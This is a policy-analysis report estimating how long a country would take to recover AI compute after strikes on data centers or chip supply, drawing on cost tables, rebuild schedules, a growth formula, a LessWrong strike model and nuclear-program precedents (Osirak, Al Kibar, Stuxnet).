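An owner that rebuilds the same kind of site could lose it again. The ordinary cost of 300 MW is about $13.2 billion at Epoch AI's typical prices, of which $9 billion pays for computing hardware and $4.2 billion for everything else. Each form of protection adds to that:

| Protection | Rough extra cost for 300 MW | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A complete standby site | $13.2 billion | Needs twice as many chips |
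| Several smaller sites | No reliable estimate | Harder to train one large model |
| One air defense battery | About $1 billion | Fast or numerous missiles can get through |
| Underground halls | $8.4 billion if every cost except hardware triples | Long construction time and exposed cooling |

Dispersing compute across several sites is probably the cheapest way for a government in a hurry to protect it. An attacker able to destroy two sites would eliminate a single 300 MW cluster, but only a third of the capacity of six 50 MW sites. Smaller sites also fit existing buildings and grid connections more easily, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that those below 100 MW are harder to find. But the owner has to arrange more permits and guards, and may lose some efficiency when training one model across all the sites.

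Air defense could stop some attacks, such as the drones that hit Amazon's Gulf sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no defense can currently protect data centers above ground from hypersonic missiles, which are fast and maneuverable. Even against easier targets, an air defense battery can run out of interceptors. A country at war would also have to take batteries away from cities and air bases, and the price in the table doesn't account for that lost protection.

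The same three authors argue that burying data centers is also impractical. They say construction would take three to five times as long as usual and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They add that the largest machines are hard to cool underground, that a buried hall would be very difficult to expand, and that a rival could sabotage the project during the long construction. They give no calculation for the times or costs.

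Their cost figure does not isolate the cost of burial. At Epoch AI's prices, a five-gigawatt site above ground costs $220 billion, including $150 billion for hardware. If burial tripled the other $70 billion, the total would rise by less than two-thirds, to $360 billion. Under the same assumption, the total for a one-gigawatt site would rise from $44 billion to $72 billion.

Existing underground sites suggest that the engineering is possible on a smaller scale. The Lefdal data center in Norway occupies a former mine, uses cold water from a fjord, and has plans for about 200 MW. Tencent has dug tunnels for servers into hills in Guizhou, in southwestern China. AI racks are so dense that they need relatively little space. If each rack draws 100 kW and takes up four square meters, including its share of the aisles, 300 MW of hardware needs 3,000 racks and about 12,000 square meters. Each of the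 two underground turbine halls at China's Baihetan dam has about that much floor space.

Removing the heat is harder. If cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the site, carrying away 300 MW takes about seven cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in six minutes. Pipes can carry that much, but the heat has to end up in a river, the sea or the air. According to Epoch AI, data centers therefore need outdoor cooling equipment, which satellites can easily spot. Burial would protect the chips, but a strike on the surface could still shut the site down until the owner repaired its power and cooling.

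The claim about time is more convincing, at least for new excavation. Three to five times Abilene's 16 months is between four and almost seven years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. If that somehow continued for five years, a buried hall that matched the largest site when digging began would open with 1/64 of the record capacity. A state could save years by using an existing mine or tunnel with enough power and water nearby. New underground halls would come much too late for a state that has just lost its compute, so they would need to be built before a war.

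### A schedule for 300 MW

A 300 MW site with Blackwell chips like those at Colossus 2 would hold the equivalent of about 350,000 H100s. In the peacetime case below, a company builds on open land and orders its own gas generators. In the emergency case, the government takes over a factory with a substation, waives permits and adds mobile generators. Both cases assume that the site is above ground and that the chips arrive on time.

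| Step | Peacetime (months from the decision) | Emergency (months from the decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 0–6 | 0–1 |
| Shell, or changes to the existing building | 6–12 | 1–3 |
| Power | 3–16 | 1–7 |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 12–16 | 2–7 |
| Racks and network | 14–17 | 4–8 |
| Testing | 17–20 | 8–9 |
| First training run on the full site | 20 | 9 |

If no steps overlapped, the peacetime project would take 35 months and the emergency one 19. The peacetime schedule is close to Abilene's, with six months added for land and permits. The emergency schedule roughly matches xAI's pace, which is optimistic for a government that has never built a cluster, so a year would be a safer estimate. At Colossus 1's pace, the first 139 MW of the site would be running after four or five months, and that capacity may be enough to resume an interrupted training run.

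A single missing part can undo the time saved. If the substation's main transformer were unusable and the government could find no substitute, a new one ordered in the first month would arrive in about month 30, and the first training run would start in month 32. In peacetime, a company that relied on the grid alone might wait two years for approval and another year for construction, and start training in month 39. An emergency project on open land would need perhaps three more months to put up a simple building shell, and longer if the site also lacked a substation.

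These times are for one site. A state that had lost three gigawatts would need ten such sites, and they would compete for the same crews, mobile generators and spare transformers. The first might open in nine months because the government could give it the best crews and equipment, but the last might take nearly as long as it would in peacetime.

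## Adding the steps up to a total delay

In an emergency, an American government might need seven months to set up power and cooling in a hall for a 300 MW cluster, and less than a week to get the chips. Nvidia can deliver the chips while crews work on the hall, so the two times should not be added together. When steps run in parallel, the total delay is the time the slowest step takes.

### The slowest step and the fastest route

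Some steps do have to wait for others, testing above all. For a single site, therefore:

First training run = the date when the last of the files, team, chips and powered hall is ready + time for installation and testing

The table applies this to a lost cluster of 300,000 H100 equivalents, using the emergency building schedule for both countries. That schedule is optimistic for China, which would need a larger site.

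| What must be ready | American owner | Chinese owner |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, if a copy exists off site | Days | Days |
| Research team | At once | At once |
| Chips, at the owner's normal share of supply | 4 months | 23 months |
| Chips, with priority over all other buyers | Under a week | 2.3 months |
| Hall with power and cooling | 7 months | 7 months |
| First run, without priority for chips | 9 months | 25 months |
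| First run, with priority for chips | 9 months | 9 months |

Priority for chips saves the Chinese owner 16 months but saves the American owner no time, because the American owner's chips arrive before the hall is ready even at the normal rate. A government that wants to shorten the delay should first identify the slowest step, since using money and legal powers on any other step will not bring the date forward.

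Getting power is usually the slowest step for American sites, even in peacetime. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that the wait for power affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. It estimated that opening a year late costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its lifetime.

A state can also try several ways of getting a cluster, and only one has to work. It could take over a surviving cluster at home within weeks or lease one abroad within weeks or months, while starting to build a new one. The delay depends on the fastest route, which takes as long as its slowest step. The nine months in the table therefore matter only if no suitable cluster survives and nobody will rent one out.

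Uncertainty makes the total delay longer than you would expect from the separate estimates. If the chips, the power and the cooling each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready by month 7, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 51 percent. An analyst who takes the most likely date for each step and picks the latest will usually be too optimistic.

### A formula for lost compute

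The dates above apply to one cluster. For a whole country, a short formula gives the delay that a one-time loss causes while planned deliveries continue:

1. Count the country's compute just before the strike as 1, and suppose that it would have grown by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it would have been gᵗ.
2. The strike destroys a fraction *f*. New chips arrive as planned, so the country has gᵗ − f.
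3. A goal that needs a stock of *L* would have been in reach after ln L ÷ ln g years. After the strike it takes ln(L + f) ÷ ln g years.
4. Subtracting the first time from the second gives:

Delay in years = ln(1 + f/L) ÷ ln g

If the strike destroys 90 percent of the compute and *g* is 2.5, the delay is 8.4 months for a goal that needs only the old stock. It falls to 4.0 months for a goal that needs 2.5 times as much and to 2.2 months for one that needs five times as much.

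The result depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but that pace is unlikely to last. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and a stock cannot keep tripling if additions to it grow more slowly than that. For example, a stock that rose from 1 to 3 in 2025 gained two units. If additions grow 2.5 times, it gains five units in 2026 and reaches 8, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. Its annual growth then falls gradually toward 2.5 times. Epoch AI also sees some signs that additions are slowing further, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

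A *g* of 2.7 is therefore reasonable for 2026. The table gives the delay in months after a 90 percent loss, with a column for OpenAI's faster growth of about fourfold a year.

| Compute the goal needs | g = 2.5 | g = 2.7 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old stock | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 times the old stock | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 times the old stock | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
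| Any of these, if deliveries also fall to a tenth | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

The delays in the first three rows are short because most of the compute a country will have in two years does not exist yet. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's stock. At a *g* of 2.7, their share is about 86 percent.

The last row is different because the strike also reduces the supply of chips. The country keeps a tenth of its stock and receives a tenth of each planned delivery, so it always has a tenth of what it had planned. Making up a factor of ten takes ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years, which is 28 months at a *g* of 2.7, and this delay does not shrink for more distant goals. Losing the supply of chips is therefore much worse than losing the chips already installed.

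### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that new chips have somewhere to run. Developers often expand at existing sites, so a strike could destroy half-built data halls along with working ones. Any lag in putting new chips into service adds to every delay in the table until builders catch up with the backlog.

A strike can also delay a model by more than it delays the stock of chips, because training requires a total amount of calculation, and the struck country does less each month than it would have otherwise. Suppose that a model needs all the calculation that the country would have done in the year after the strike. At a *g* of 2.7, losing 90 percent of its compute delays the model by about four and a half months. The stock formula gives a delay of three and a half months in reaching the compute planned for the end of that year.

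The formula treats all compute as interchangeable, although a hundred small sites cannot easily do the work of one large cluster. It also leaves out further attacks, pooling, better algorithms and changes in spending. A separate model covers most of these.

### The 2026 strike model

The most detailed public estimate comes from a quantitative model of physical attacks on American and Chinese compute, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The post condenses a longer paper whose appendix explains the method, and it links to the code and an interactive version. The model works in four steps:

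1. It sets a goal in effective compute, such as the amount needed for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers or for superintelligence. Both goals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
2. It takes the growth of world compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the total between countries and sites.
3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how fast compute and AI labor improve algorithms.
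4. It compares the dates at which the country reaches the goal with and without the strike.

The scenarios differ in what the attacker destroys and for how long.

| What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon outweigh the loss |
| The chip supply chain | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less effect once powerful models exist |
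| Both | A peak delay not much longer than for the supply chain alone, but the effect lasts until later in AI development |
| Both, plus 90 percent of the new compute every month | The longest delay |

An attack on the supply chain works best early, when most of the compute the country will need hasn't been made yet. By the time AI systems are powerful enough to alarm a rival, the country has already installed much of that compute. Destroying the installed chips as well makes the country depend on new ones again.

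The post's summary gives a delay of roughly one to five years, but its text says that no scenario delayed superintelligence by more than three years if the attack came in the last year before it. Both can be true if delays of three to five years require an earlier attack, when the supply chain matters more and algorithms improve more slowly. The post does not state this, but its supply chain results suggest it.

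The range of one to five years describes extensive attacks and is too long for a strike on data centers alone. If the peak delay from attacking the supply chain is at most five years, and is nearly ten times the peak delay from destroying existing compute, then the latter is at most a little over half a year. The simple formula gives two to eight months for the same kind of loss.

The formula also comes close to the upper end. If the factories deliver a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of those, the country receives 1 percent of its planned additions. At a *g* of 2.7, regaining its old stock would take about four and a half years. That assumes the factories stay at a tenth of their planned output throughout, which is plausible but not certain. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production,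 and a government in a hurry might repair a damaged factory sooner.

### How much pooling offsets

In the strike model, pooling the country's compute nearly cancels the effect of even the combined attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, pooling can leave the leading laboratory with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, because in the model the country pools its compute only if it is attacked.

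The formula reproduces the pattern. The table shows how far the leader falls behind its own peacetime schedule for research compute when *g* is 2.7. It again assumes that the leader normally spends 63 percent of its compute on research and that pooling gives it 90 percent of the country's compute.

| Loss | Leader had 25 percent of the country's compute | Leader had 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of compute, with deliveries continuing | Ahead of its schedule after 1 month | Ahead after 4 months |
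| The same, with deliveries cut to a tenth | 7 months behind | 15 months behind |
| The same cut, without pooling | 28 months behind | 28 months behind |

A government that had already pooled the country's compute before the attack would get no benefit from this offset. The post that presents the strike model says nationalization is likely in a serious race, which makes this largest offset less likely to be available by the time of a strike. The table also leaves out the difficulty of training across scattered sites, which matters most in the first months.

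### Whether funding would hold up

An attack would probably frighten off private investors and insurers, according to the strike model's post, and the country would then keep to its building plans only if the government paid in their place. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, but that expansion took place in peacetime, when lenders' collateral was not under attack.

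If deliveries fell to half of the planned number after a 90 percent loss, the delays would change as follows, again with a *g* of 2.7:

| Compute the goal needs | Full deliveries | Half deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| The old stock | 7.8 months | 12.4 months |
| 2.5 times the old stock | 3.7 months | 10.2 months |
| 5 times the old stock | 2.0 months | 9.3 months |

For the more distant goals, losing investment does much more harm than losing the chips. If deliveries are halved, the delay never falls below about eight months, because the country has only half of its planned compute for as long as spending stays low. If the government or stock market investors hesitated, a two-month setback could become a nine-month one.

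### China's share of compute

In the strike model, China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will close off some imports, smuggling and rentals. The starting figure fits ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which is 14 percent of the 20 million that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A decline is consistent with the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, but its size is a guess.

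China's share of world compute affects when it reaches a fixed goal more than it affects how long a strike delays it. With a share of 9 percent instead of 14, and the same growth rate, China would reach the goal about five months later even without a strike. A strike would then delay it slightly less, because the goal is a larger multiple of its present stock. If the goal requires half of today's world compute, losing 90 percent of its stock would delay China by 2.7 months at a 14 percent share and 1.8 months at 9 percent.

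China's growth rate matters more. Its new supply of 132,000 H100 equivalents a month is about 5.5 percent of the 2.4 million it can use at home for frontier training. If deliveries rise in proportion to the stock, *g* is about 1.9. After a 90 percent loss, China would then need almost 12 months to regain its old stock, and it would reach five times that stock three months later than it would have without the loss. If deliveries also fell to a tenth, the delay would be about three and a half years. So China would recover more slowly than the United States from the same proportional loss.

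### How fast algorithms improve

How long a shortage of chips lasts also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates of the annual gain differ by a factor of about three:

- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months until 2019. That is a gain of 1.7 times a year.
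- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a halving every eight months, or 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range runs from five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the gain at about four times a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

Suppose a strike on clusters and factories leaves a country with a tenth of its planned compute for years. The delay then depends on the annual gain from algorithms, which the formula can include by multiplying *g* by that gain. But research would also slow, to 32 percent of its planned pace under the square-root rule from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The table shows the delay to a tenfold increase in effective compute with and without this slowdown, for a *g* of 2.7.

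| Annual gain from algorithms | Delay if research keeps its full pace | Delay if research slows to 32 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 months | 28 months |
| 1.7 times | 18 months | 29 months |
| 2.8 times | 14 months | 28 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 27 months |
| 5.3 times | 10 months | 26 months |

A slower rate of algorithmic progress lengthens the delay considerably if research is unaffected by the strike. If research slows with compute, the rate hardly matters, because fast progress makes up for missing chips but also means the country loses more for each month its researchers cannot run experiments. The actual delay probably lies between the two columns, because the country could copy published methods and ideas from its rivals. The strike model assumes that an improved algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some improvements help only in very large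 training runs, a country with few chips would benefit less from them.

The same reasoning gives a minimum delay from a single strike. With a 90 percent loss, a *g* of 2.7 and full deliveries, research that follows the square-root rule loses about six months of algorithmic progress while the chip stock recovers. New chips do not restore that progress, so at the algorithmic rates of 1.7 to 4 times a year, the country stays two to four months behind permanently unless it gets the missing ideas from elsewhere.

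*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, provides a rough check. It estimates that ten times as much compute puts a country one to two years ahead. By that estimate, a country stuck at a tenth of its planned compute is about one to two years behind where it would have been, and most of the first column falls in that range. The estimate fits the first column better than the second because it assumes that good ideas spread quickly between countries.

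### When software progress feeds on itself

The strike model's three-year limit rests on the stronger assumption that AI will speed up AI research. With compute growing 2.7 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8 times, effective compute grows about 7.6 times a year, and a tenfold shortage takes 14 months to make up. If AI systems doing the research raised that growth to 100 times a year, making up the same shortage would take six months.

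The main uncertainty in the model is whether AI would still accelerate research after a strike, since the AIs doing the research need chips too. A country left with a tenth of its compute might keep enough AI labor to maintain the acceleration, or it might drop back to the pace of human researchers just when the acceleration had begun. If it dropped back, a late strike could delay it far longer than the model suggests. If AI doesn't speed up research much, a late strike would cause about the same delay as an early one that left the same shortage of compute.

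Nobody has observed such an acceleration, let alone one interrupted by the loss of most of a country's chips. The three-year limit is therefore much less certain than the result that a one-time loss of installed chips eventually makes little difference, which follows from growth rates that Epoch AI has measured.

### Estimates for three cases

The table gives this reference's own estimates, not published ones, of the time after the strike for a country with American growth rates and building speeds. In the first case, the country loses one cluster of 300,000 H100 equivalents, at most 2.5 percent of American compute. In the second, it loses 90 percent of its compute. In the third, its deliveries of new chips also fall by 90 percent. All three cases assume that model weights and staff survive, funding continues, the government does not pool compute, and no second attack follows.

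| Milestone | One cluster lost | Most clusters lost | Clusters and chip supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored service, at reduced volume | Days to weeks | Weeks to 2 months | Weeks to 2 months |
| Resumed run, at about its former speed | Weeks on a similar surviving cluster; otherwise 9–12 months | 9–12 months, or sooner if a large cluster survives | 9–18 months, using finished chips not yet installed |
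| Regained stock | Under a month | 8–20 months | 2–3 years |
| Regained place, to within a month | Under a month | At least 2½ years | Not until some time after the factories recover |

A country that lost most of its clusters would need 8 to 20 months to regain its stock of compute. The lower figure comes from the formula and requires that the halls for planned deliveries be ready on time. The upper figure is the time a new site takes in peacetime, because the last of many rebuilt sites would have to wait for crews and transformers. According to the formula, the country would regain its place after about 29 months, or later if it could not make up the lost research.

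In the first case, the owner of the lost cluster would face a longer delay than the table suggests. National compute would recover within weeks because the country's other companies would receive their planned chips, but the owner would wait about four months for replacements and longer for a building. A leading laboratory could lose its position to a domestic competitor even though the state had lost almost nothing.

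China would take longer to recover wherever the wait for new chips determines the delay. It would need two to three months to return to its previous stock of chips after losing one cluster of the same size, 12 to 20 months after losing most of its clusters, and three to four years if its chip supply failed too. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong or continued access to rented chips abroad could shorten each of these times.

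## Checking the estimate against Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

No state has ever lost most of its AI compute, so nobody can check these estimates against a real recovery. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs that also destroyed costly, specialized equipment but left most of the experts alive. Three older cases left enough evidence to be useful: Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Stuxnet, malware that probably wrecked about a thousand machines at an Iranian plant. These cases can't confirm how many months an AI recovery would take, because bomb programs don't grow the way AI compute does. But they can show whether recovery depended on the factors the estimates treat as decisive, such as the supply of new equipment and the slowest step in rebuilding.

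A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel as the reactor runs, and chemists can separate it for use in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that best sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent for a weapon. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 collects near the middle.

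### What Iraq lost in 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that Iraq still had its scientists, several kilograms of enriched uranium, and pumps, heat exchangers and generators that it hoped to reuse.

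The project had already recovered from two earlier attacks. In April 1979, explosions at a French factory, which Reiter attributes to Israeli agents, damaged both reactor cores intended for Iraq. In September 1980, Iranian aircraft hit the site but did only minor damage, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. France continued with the project both times. After the 1981 strike, which did far more damage, France declined to rebuild the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Iraq had the money and lacked only a willing supplier.

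Iraq then tried to design its own reactor, partly from salvaged parts. It began in 1985 and had essentially given up by 1988. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, later reported that the work never went beyond theoretical studies.

### The larger program that followed

Iraq put much more effort into enrichment. Reiter's figures show how the program changed:

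| | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Main source of bomb material | Plutonium from Osirak, if Iraq could divert it | Enriched uranium |
| Foreigners watching | French technicians and IAEA inspectors | None at the secret sites |

Saddam Hussein had kept Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in prison since 1979. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to work on a bomb, and Jafar eventually ran the program. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors continued to confirm that the Osirak reactor was in ruins while the weapons work took place elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion, leaving enough of the structure standing for quick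 repairs.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the strike had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but it also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower method. The program was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The Duelfer Report, a 2004 US government account of Iraq's weapons programs, similarly says that Iraq turned to secret enrichment by the mid-1980s because it had lost the reactor and failed to replace it (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

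Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what existed before the strike. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, which would mean the strike enlarged an existing program. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist whom former colleagues and inspectors have accused of exaggerating. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, says weapons work began only after the strike. Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement, but Braut-Hegghammer's finding supports Khadduri. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb, so the strike may not account for all of the growth.

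### How long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that the 1,000 centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program before either estimate could be tested.

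Defenders of Israel's strike on Osiraq point out that Iraq never built a bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council staff member, argues that the strike delayed Saddam just long enough to leave him without a bomb in 1991, after which he never had another chance. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for the strike Reiter considers the best argued, says that it closed the plutonium route and pushed Iraq into enrichment, where the technical and supply problems proved too great. He adds that Iraq might otherwise have spent the money on secret reactors. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that the strike devastated the program and hardened Saddam's resolve.

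Measuring the delay requires knowing when Osirak would have produced enough plutonium for a bomb, and experts disagreed widely about that. The table is based on the assumptions that the reactor started in January 1982, that nobody stopped Iraq from taking the plutonium, and that a bomb takes 5 kilograms. It compares the resulting date with January 1994, by which time enrichment would have produced enough uranium.

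| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Enough for one bomb | Lead over enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | August 1982 | Over 11 years |
| France | 4 kg | Spring 1983 | Almost 11 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | Mid-1984 | 9½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | Early 1987 | 7 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | One bomb's worth in 10 to 30 years | 1992 to 2012 | Between 2 years ahead and 18 years behind |

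Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, which would have been enough for a bomb in under three months. Reiter thinks the real figure was probably much lower.

All of these dates depend on Iraq deceiving the people watching the reactor. French technicians were there every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France would have noticed as the supplier. France planned to switch to a less enriched fuel that was poorly suited to making plutonium, although it might not have insisted on the change without the strike.

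Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics of the inspections argued that Iraq could have worked between visits, blacked out any cameras or kept inspectors away, as it did for a few months after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. If he is right that France would have detected any diversion and stopped deliveries, Osirak would never have produced a bomb, and the strike probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

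Even if he is wrong about the inspections, the strike may not have caused much delay. In 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several weapon design problems that they would have faced with either plutonium or enriched uranium. Plutonium from 1983 would therefore have sat unused for at least eight years, much as replacement chips can sit unused until a hall has power. If the design was not ready before 1991, the strike delayed the first bomb by at most the two or three years between then and when the centrifuges were expected to be finished.

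That limit could be too low, because Iraq might have worked harder on the design if it had already had plutonium. It also relies on Jafar's forecast for centrifuges that Iraq never finished building. Still, the evidence gives little support to former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak's 2002 estimate that the delay was as long as 15 years.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007, Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. Fuhrmann reports that North Korea was helping build it, and that Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA and others from learning more. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it.

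Syria's dependence on North Korea is probably part of the reason it did not rebuild the reactor. The UN Security Council had banned North Korea from exporting nuclear technology in 2006, and after the strike other governments had more reason to watch for a second delivery. Syria could not easily look for a new supplier, because ordering another reactor would have undermined its claim that it had never had one.

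Syria also had little nuclear industry of its own. Its only other known reactor was a very small research model from China. Like Syria, Iraq failed to replace a foreign reactor, but it had enough money and scientists to try enrichment instead. Syria had less of both, and nobody has found a Syrian enrichment program close to the scale of Iraq's.

The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding far harder. The government lost control of much of the country, including the area around Al Kibar, which the Islamic State held for several years. But the war started three and a half years after the strike, so it cannot explain why Syria made no known attempt to rebuild before then. Syria may have decided that another reactor would provoke another strike. These explanations are compatible, and the available evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

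Syria's long delay does not show how long a determined state would need to rebuild, because the Syrian government may have been able to start again and chosen not to.

### What happened to the centrifuges at Natanz

Computer security companies discovered Stuxnet in mid-2010. Analysts believe it broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while hiding the trouble from the operators. Many experts suspect the United States and Israel created it.

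The best data come from the IAEA, which regularly inspected the Natanz plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used its reports to estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 12 percent of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. Up to 10 percent of centrifuges of this type failed in a normal year, so the plant lost somewhat more than a year's worth in a few months.

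Most of the visible damage was in one section of the plant, which had 18 groups of 164 centrifuges:

| IAEA report | Groups enriching uranium | Groups ready but not enriching | Groups disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | At least 11 |

In August 2010, six of the groups were still out of use. By November, Iran was feeding uranium into about 1,000 more centrifuges, though the IAEA did not say where in the plant they were.

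Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* adds accounts from diplomats who had seen IAEA records. The agency's cameras recorded workers carrying out crates of broken equipment over about six months, and two diplomats put the number of machines at 900 to 1,000. Replacements arrived almost at once. One diplomat said the Iranians were determined that no IAEA report would show a fall in production.

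They seem to have succeeded. Albright and colleagues report that the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power plants or be enriched further for bombs, increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. Output then held steady for many months, but well below what the centrifuges should have been able to produce. The plant also needed more raw uranium for the same output, which suggests it was working less efficiently.

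The table helps explain how output could rise while so many machines were breaking. Six groups in this section were enriching uranium both before and after the worst of the breakage, while nearly all of the idle groups disappeared. Iran may have lost mostly idle machines, or it may have quickly replaced the working ones it lost. The idle groups were still a loss, because several had been enriching uranium a few months earlier, before something interrupted them.

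Production did stop briefly in mid-November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond raised the possibility in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that Stuxnet was responsible. But Iran gave no reason for the stoppage, and it might have shut the plant down to remove the malware.

### Whether Stuxnet delayed Iran at all

The disagreement is partly about whether Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation because parts of its code match the Natanz centrifuges, but they could not confirm that the plant used the control equipment Stuxnet looked for. Poorly made parts could also have caused the failures. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they were refurbishing machines that had been idle for months, although President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that malware had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. *Are Cyber-Weapons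 Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) judges the evidence for Stuxnet's impact to be circumstantial and inconclusive.

The experts also measure delay in different ways:

| Source | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Draft report by Albright's institute, quoted by Warrick | It delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium |
| Jon Lindsay, University of Toronto | At best, it temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment |
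| Ivanka Barzashka, King's College London | It caused no setback and may have helped Iran |

Lindsay's judgment appears in a Cato Institute article, which also reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Barzashka finds that Iran's production grew from its earlier level, while Albright and colleagues also compare it with what the plant should have produced and find a shortfall. In the AI estimates, the first comparison corresponds to regained stock and the second to regained place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. She does not count this as a setback, but it would be one under the definition of delay used here for AI.

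The delay would still have been short. If all 8,692 centrifuges would otherwise have been working, losing 1,000 for nine months would have reduced output by about one month's production. Iran's stockpile grew by an average of 124 kilograms a month between 2008 and 2013, so a month's production was about 1.5 percent of the final total. Likewise, a single loss of AI chips matters less over time if new deliveries continue.

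Barzashka argues that Stuxnet benefited Iran in two ways. It made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, which made later cyberattacks harder, and it led other governments to believe the program had suffered a serious setback while Iran continued its work. The first is plausible, since Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that the malware revealed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found. The second is harder to establish, because the IAEA kept publishing figures that showed production continuing.

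Albright's institute also mentions harm that doesn't show up in production figures. Iran was thought to have limited supplies of some of the metals it needed to make centrifuges, so a second loss of the same size might have been harder to replace. The attack probably also made staff less confident in their equipment.

### Which conditions went with recovery

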